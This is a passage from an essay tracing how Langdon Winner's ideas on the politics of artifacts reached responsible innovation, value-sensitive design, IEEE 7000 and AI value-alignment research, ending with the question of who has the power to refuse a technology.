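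The research councils paying for the project therefore made the test conditional on a review. An independent panel chaired by Macnaghten applied five criteria. The team had to show that it had identified the risks and made them acceptable, and that the test complied with regulations. It also had to communicate the project's purpose clearly, describe possible applications and impacts and plan to review them, and find ways to understand the views of the public and other stakeholders. In June 2011 the panel judged that the team had met the first two criteria but needed to do more on the other three. The councils postponed the test.

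In 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called off the test, citing the lack of rules for geoengineering and concern over a patent application involving people connected with the project. The rest of the research went on. SPICE shows that a funder can hold up an experiment for reasons other than safety, and the delay gave the scientists time to reconsider. But the panel did not forbid the test, and the patent might have caused trouble even without the review. Macnaghten was also assessing a process he had helped to run.

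### Beyond risk

An ordinary safety review would probably have let the SPICE test go ahead. Stilgoe and his coauthors argue that such reviews leave out much of what worries people, including why researchers are doing the work, who will benefit and who is in control. Winner had made a related argument in "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*. He thought calling a danger a "risk" favors the people who create it, because we normally take risks in the hope of some gain. People who call a factory's waste a hazard will naturally want to get rid of it, but once they call it a risk, they start weighing costs against benefits, and scientific uncertainty becomes a reason to delay action.

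Winner advised people to stay out of debates about risk when they could describe a problem in plainer terms, whereas responsible innovation keeps risk assessment and adds questions about purpose, as the SPICE criteria did. The citation of his 1986 book makes Winner a possible source for those questions, but British researchers, including Macnaghten, had also learned from the dispute over genetically modified crops that public objections went well beyond safety.

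### The European version

RRI is the European Commission's version of responsible innovation. René von Schomberg, who worked at the Commission, defined it as an open process in which innovators and other members of society respond to each other, with a view to the ethical acceptability, sustainability and social desirability of innovation and its "marketable products". He took his standards of what is desirable largely from the European Union's treaties. This gives RRI public goals that governments have already agreed to, which answers the worry that a few experts will impose their own values. But his definition also assumes that the process will end in something to sell, which makes it harder to ask Winner's question about whether to have a technology at all.

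The Delft philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven connected VSD to responsible innovation in *Value Sensitive Design and Responsible Innovation* (2013). He argued that a good innovation can let people meet two obligations that previously conflicted. One of his examples was the smart electricity meter, which can help save energy but also reveal what people do at home. The upper house of the Dutch parliament refused to make such meters compulsory in 2009, largely because of privacy. Van den Hoven concluded that engineers should have designed for privacy from the start. The case also supports Winner, because the legislature's refusal forced the meter's supporters to reconsider.

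### Where are the politics?

In *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* (2014), Michiel van Oudheusden argued that advocates of responsible innovation pay too little attention to power, both in the wider world and within their own deliberations. Somebody decides who attends, what is on the agenda and what counts as a reasonable contribution, and participants have very different resources. An appeal to shared responsibility can hide that they want incompatible things. Winner made a similar complaint about the tomato harvester, arguing that institutions had favored large growers long before anyone could have met to discuss the machine.

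Defenders can fairly reply that the 2013 framework does not ignore power altogether, since it includes questions about who benefits and who is in control. They can also point out that the SPICE review had real consequences, because the panel's doubts led the councils to delay the experiment. But the panel had this effect only because the councils controlled the money and had agreed in advance to make the test depend on a review. A private company that funds its own experiment does not have to submit to such a review unless a law requires it.

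## How much of this reached AI governance?

Technical standards can influence how companies work even where public funders can't, and VSD has had a documented influence on one such standard. In June 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes many computing standards, approved IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. The standard applies to all kinds of products and services, including AI, and IEEE (2021) lists it as active. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, adopted the same text in November 2022 as part of *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022).

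### From VSD to IEEE 7000

The connection with VSD goes back to the start of the project. The project's scope description, reproduced by StandICT.eu, a European catalog of technology standards, lists value-sensitive design among the expected requirements. Sarah Spiekermann, the vice-chair of the working group, had already combined VSD with participatory design and risk management in a 2014 textbook. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) credit VSD with the "conceptual analysis" that their method uses, but complain that VSD, despite its case studies, never gave companies a strict process to follow.

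This is strong evidence that VSD influenced the standard, but it barely qualifies as middle-grade evidence that Winner did. The path runs from the standard to VSD, and from VSD to Suchman's paper in Friedman's 1997 volume, and an engineer could follow IEEE 7000 exactly without having heard of Winner.

### What a design team has to do

An organization that uses IEEE 7000 should first commit time, money and the support of its leaders. It appoints a Value Lead who knows enough about ethics and engineering to connect the two, but everyone else remains responsible for ethics as well. The team then describes how the system will work and where people will use it. One of Spiekermann and Winkler's examples is an app that tracks customers' locations inside a fashion store for older shoppers.

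Next, the team and a broad group of stakeholders ask three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism: what human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to the character of the people it affects in the long term?
- Duty ethics: which of the team's own principles does it affect that they think society should preserve?

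Where the local culture has another ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question. Answering these questions for a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 values that the platform might violate and 63 that it might promote.

Teams are not supposed to begin with an official list of values, because a list may steer them. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, students who had read a list that included privacy chose privacy as the store's most important ethical challenge. Students who had instead visited the store and talked to older customers chose helpfulness. But the groups differed in both the list and the visit, so the visit may explain the result better than the list does.

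The team sorts the answers into core values, such as helpfulness, and the qualities that support or undermine each one, such as quick access to a sales assistant. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy, which is the step that comes from VSD. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values by their importance to the organization. They use seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and whether the organization would be using people merely as a means. They also consider laws and existing guidelines, which might move privacy above helpfulness.

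If the company decides to invest in the system, the team turns each pair of value and quality into an "ethical value requirement" and enters it in a Value Register. For privacy and informed consent, the requirement might be that laypeople can instantly find and understand the information they need. Where possible, the team adds testable thresholds. Some requirements concern the organization rather than the software, since a help button is useless if the store has too few staff to answer it. Engineers then derive the technical requirements, considering the risks to each value.

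The register connects a value to a particular feature. According to the version of the article published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), a company can use the register to review why it made or failed to make a decision. If a value does not turn out as planned after launch, the company can record this and begin a new analysis.

This record makes IEEE 7000 easier to check than VSD, because an auditor can compare the register with the product. It is less clear that the products are better. Spiekermann and Winkler both helped write the standard, and the figures from the telemedicine project show that the three questions produce many concerns but don't show whether the company acted on them. Use of the standard is also "wholly voluntary", according to IEEE.

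### Values in a system that learns

A Value Register is hardest to keep accurate when the product changes by itself. In 2020 Ibo van de Poel took up this problem by extending to AI his and Peter Kroes's definition of embodied values. He distinguished three kinds of value:

- Intended values are those that the designers want a system to serve.
- Embodied values are those that the designers intended and that the system does serve when people use it properly.
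- Realized values are those that the system serves in practice.

A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, although its designers intended it to. A self-driving car may embody safety and still crash in exceptional circumstances. Distinguishing between what designers intend, what the design embodies and what happens in use helps to locate a fault. If the design is sound but people use it badly, they may need to change how they use it. If the design does not serve the intended value, designers have to change it. If nobody foresaw the result, designers may need to add a value, such as fairness, to their aims.

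Van de Poel divides an AI system into five kinds of component. Like older systems, it contains technical objects, people and the rules people follow. It also contains artificial agents, which act and adapt on their own, and technical norms, the coded rules that govern those agents. An agent that learns may stop serving a value its designers built in, which van de Poel calls "disembodying" the value. He recommends constant monitoring, human oversight and redesign, and suggests that designers might prevent the system from changing some technical norms. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, he considers AI systems harder to control than traditional ones because they learn.

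Van de Poel cites Winner directly when discussing unintended harms. A recommender system built to serve customers, for example, may trap them in filter bubbles, where they see mostly opinions like their own. By Van de Poel's definition, the system does not embody this harm, because nobody intended it. But he quotes Winner's remark in *Autonomous Technology* that unintended consequences "are not not intended", meaning that nobody designs to prevent them even though nobody aims for them. Van de Poel concludes that once a bad effect occurs systematically, designers are obliged to design for the opposite value.

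This partly fixes the definition's failure to cover the tomato harvester. Once the University of California's engineers could see that the machine was driving out small growers, they would have had a duty to act. But van de Poel assigns this duty to designers and users, and it gives the pickers no right to stop the machine.

In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) turned these ideas into a version of VSD for AI. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select tax returns for extra scrutiny. The designers can exclude ethnicity, as well as postal codes, which may stand in for it. The network may still learn a biased rule that nobody wrote and that is hard to find by inspecting the network.

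Umbrello and van de Poel make three changes to VSD. They add seven principles from research on "AI for social good", such as releasing a system in small steps, to help designers turn broad values into technical requirements. They also distinguish the values a system should promote from those it must respect. The first come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and the second are the four principles of the European Union's expert group on AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Finally, they extend VSD to the whole life of the system, so designers keep testing and revising it after release.

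Umbrello and van de Poel's example is Corona Datenspende, an app through which people in Germany could donate health data from smartphones and smartwatches during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government said it was voluntary, but an employer or a transport company might have begun to require it. Hiding users' names would not have prevented this, so they recommend a series of trials, starting small, to see how such apps affect behavior. They analyzed the app after its release, so the example shows how the method works but not whether it would have produced a better app.

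Umbrello and van de Poel cite the chapter by Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum that draws on Winner, but not Winner himself, so this is again evidence of the middle grade. Their use of the EU's principles shows influence in the other direction, from AI governance to VSD.

### Winner in research on AI alignment

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, cites nothing by Winner and only one paper on VSD, about care robots. He rejects the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then load whatever values they like. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. This fits utilitarianism, which also aims to maximize something, more easily than it fits a theory of individual rights.

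Gabriel's view that a technique is more compatible with some principles than with others resembles the weak form of Winner's claim about inherently political technologies. But this similarity is the weakest grade of evidence for Winner's influence, and Gabriel is writing about moral theories, not power. His discussion of politics draws on John Rawls and other political philosophers. He argues that because people disagree about morality, the task is to find principles for AI that are fair to everyone, not to let some people impose their views on the rest.

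A year later, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) drew openly on Winner. It credits him with three ideas: artifacts can have political properties, people are tempted to adapt their ends to powerful means, and technologies can encourage certain kinds of social organization. It illustrates the first with the story of Moses's bridges, which it retells as fact. It illustrates the third with Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI favors centralized government because it needs large datasets and a lot of computing power, though it also refers readers to an opposing view.

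Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that technologists should consider early on "whether to develop certain technologies at all", while they still have more latitude. This is strong evidence of Winner's influence, because the chapter cites him directly and uses several of his ideas, including the one VSD has most trouble with. However, the chapter is mainly about how to align AI, not whether to build it. They complain that researchers have concentrated on aligning one system with one person, and they call for more democratic forms of alignment.

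*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report that Gabriel also led, cites Winner for the idea that people who create technologies are engaged in "a world-making activity", before discussing biased algorithms in policing, health care and lending. The citation supports a general point about technology and values, as does the one in the 2013 framework for responsible innovation. Because Gabriel had a leading part in both this report and the work discussed above, they show that Winner reached one prominent researcher and his coauthors, but are weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

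Other research suggests that the field has paid less attention to Winner's main subject. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers mention political risk less often than other reasons for their work. It adds that the debate over which values to build in and who decides does little to reduce this risk. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, which recalls Winner's attack on vague talk of values. It also repeats a charge by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the field's technical focus, together with its warnings about threats to human survival, helps developers evade accountability. This may be true of some developers, but it doesn't follow from the warnings, since someone can worry about a catastrophe and also want outsiders to inspect the system.

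### The politics of language models

*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) also extends Winner's question to language models. It treats his essay as a "prime articulation" of the idea that artifacts carry some of their makers' positions and political arrangements. It argues that a language model differs from earlier artifacts because people read its output as if someone were speaking, although the model cannot be held to account for what it produces. The paper therefore proposes studying a model's "positionality", the point of view from which it seems to speak. On this view, even a neutral tone is a position, and a model can influence its users without intending anything.

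This is a useful addition to Winner, whose bridges and machines affected what people could do but did not talk to them. But focusing on a model's point of view may distract from who holds power. Two models could give the same answers while one runs on its user's laptop and the other in a company's data center, where the company can change or withdraw it. *From Bias to Positionality* notes that models can give answers from either place, but Winner would probably have started with that difference.

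Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, consider autobiographies written by language models. They argue that the politics of AI develops as people interpret a system's output, in relation to one another and over time, and is not only hidden inside a "black box". For example, someone might gradually accept a model's version of their life. This resembles Winner's concern with how technology changes the way people live, but the emphasis on interpretation is closer to his critics, Woolgar and Cooper.

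### Who can say no?

Value-sensitive design and IEEE 7000 mostly help people build a system well, but Winner also asked whether it should be built and who should decide. IEEE 7000 leaves some room for refusal, because values are ranked before the company decides whether to invest, and stakeholders who thought the system bad for society could object at that point. But the company still makes the decision, and it also chooses whether to follow the standard.

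Evidence from inside companies supports the objection. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes meeting a user experience worker, whom he calls Francine, in San Francisco in 2018. Francine and her colleagues at a large software company had learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families at international borders. When the client asked for help with its software, she and a coworker drafted a letter explaining why this violated their values. Her manager was supportive, but a senior executive basically told her to do her job. The company hired an outside contractor to help the client instead.

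Francine had already noticed a problem and spoken up, as designers of values tools hope workers will. In the end she did not have to do the work herself, but this made no difference to the families. One case cannot show how often this happens, and nobody was testing VSD. But Wong also reviews many studies of technology workers that describe similar obstacles, such as business priorities, a lack of support and too little power to change a product. He notes that researchers often evaluate values tools in laboratories or classrooms, where these obstacles are largely absent.

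Companies also write many of the principles for AI. Gabriel cites a survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 ethics documents, the largest share of which came from private industry. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The documents converged on principles such as transparency and fairness, but differed on what these meant and how to apply them.

Defenders of standards and public participation can reply that both may change who decides. IEEE offers its standards for use in laws and regulations, so a legislature could make a voluntary process compulsory. Wong recommends going beyond tools to redesign company procedures, such as privacy reviews and risk assessments, and to work on law and policy. Gabriel sees a case for letting people vote on the principles for powerful AI, because a vote can give those principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone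 cannot.

The better evidence for this reply comes from outside AI. Objections to the Dutch smart meters and to the SPICE test had an effect because the bodies that took them up controlled the law or the funding. A law requiring companies to keep a Value Register would help regulators and the public see what a company had considered, but they would also need the legal power to refuse a product in order to stop it.
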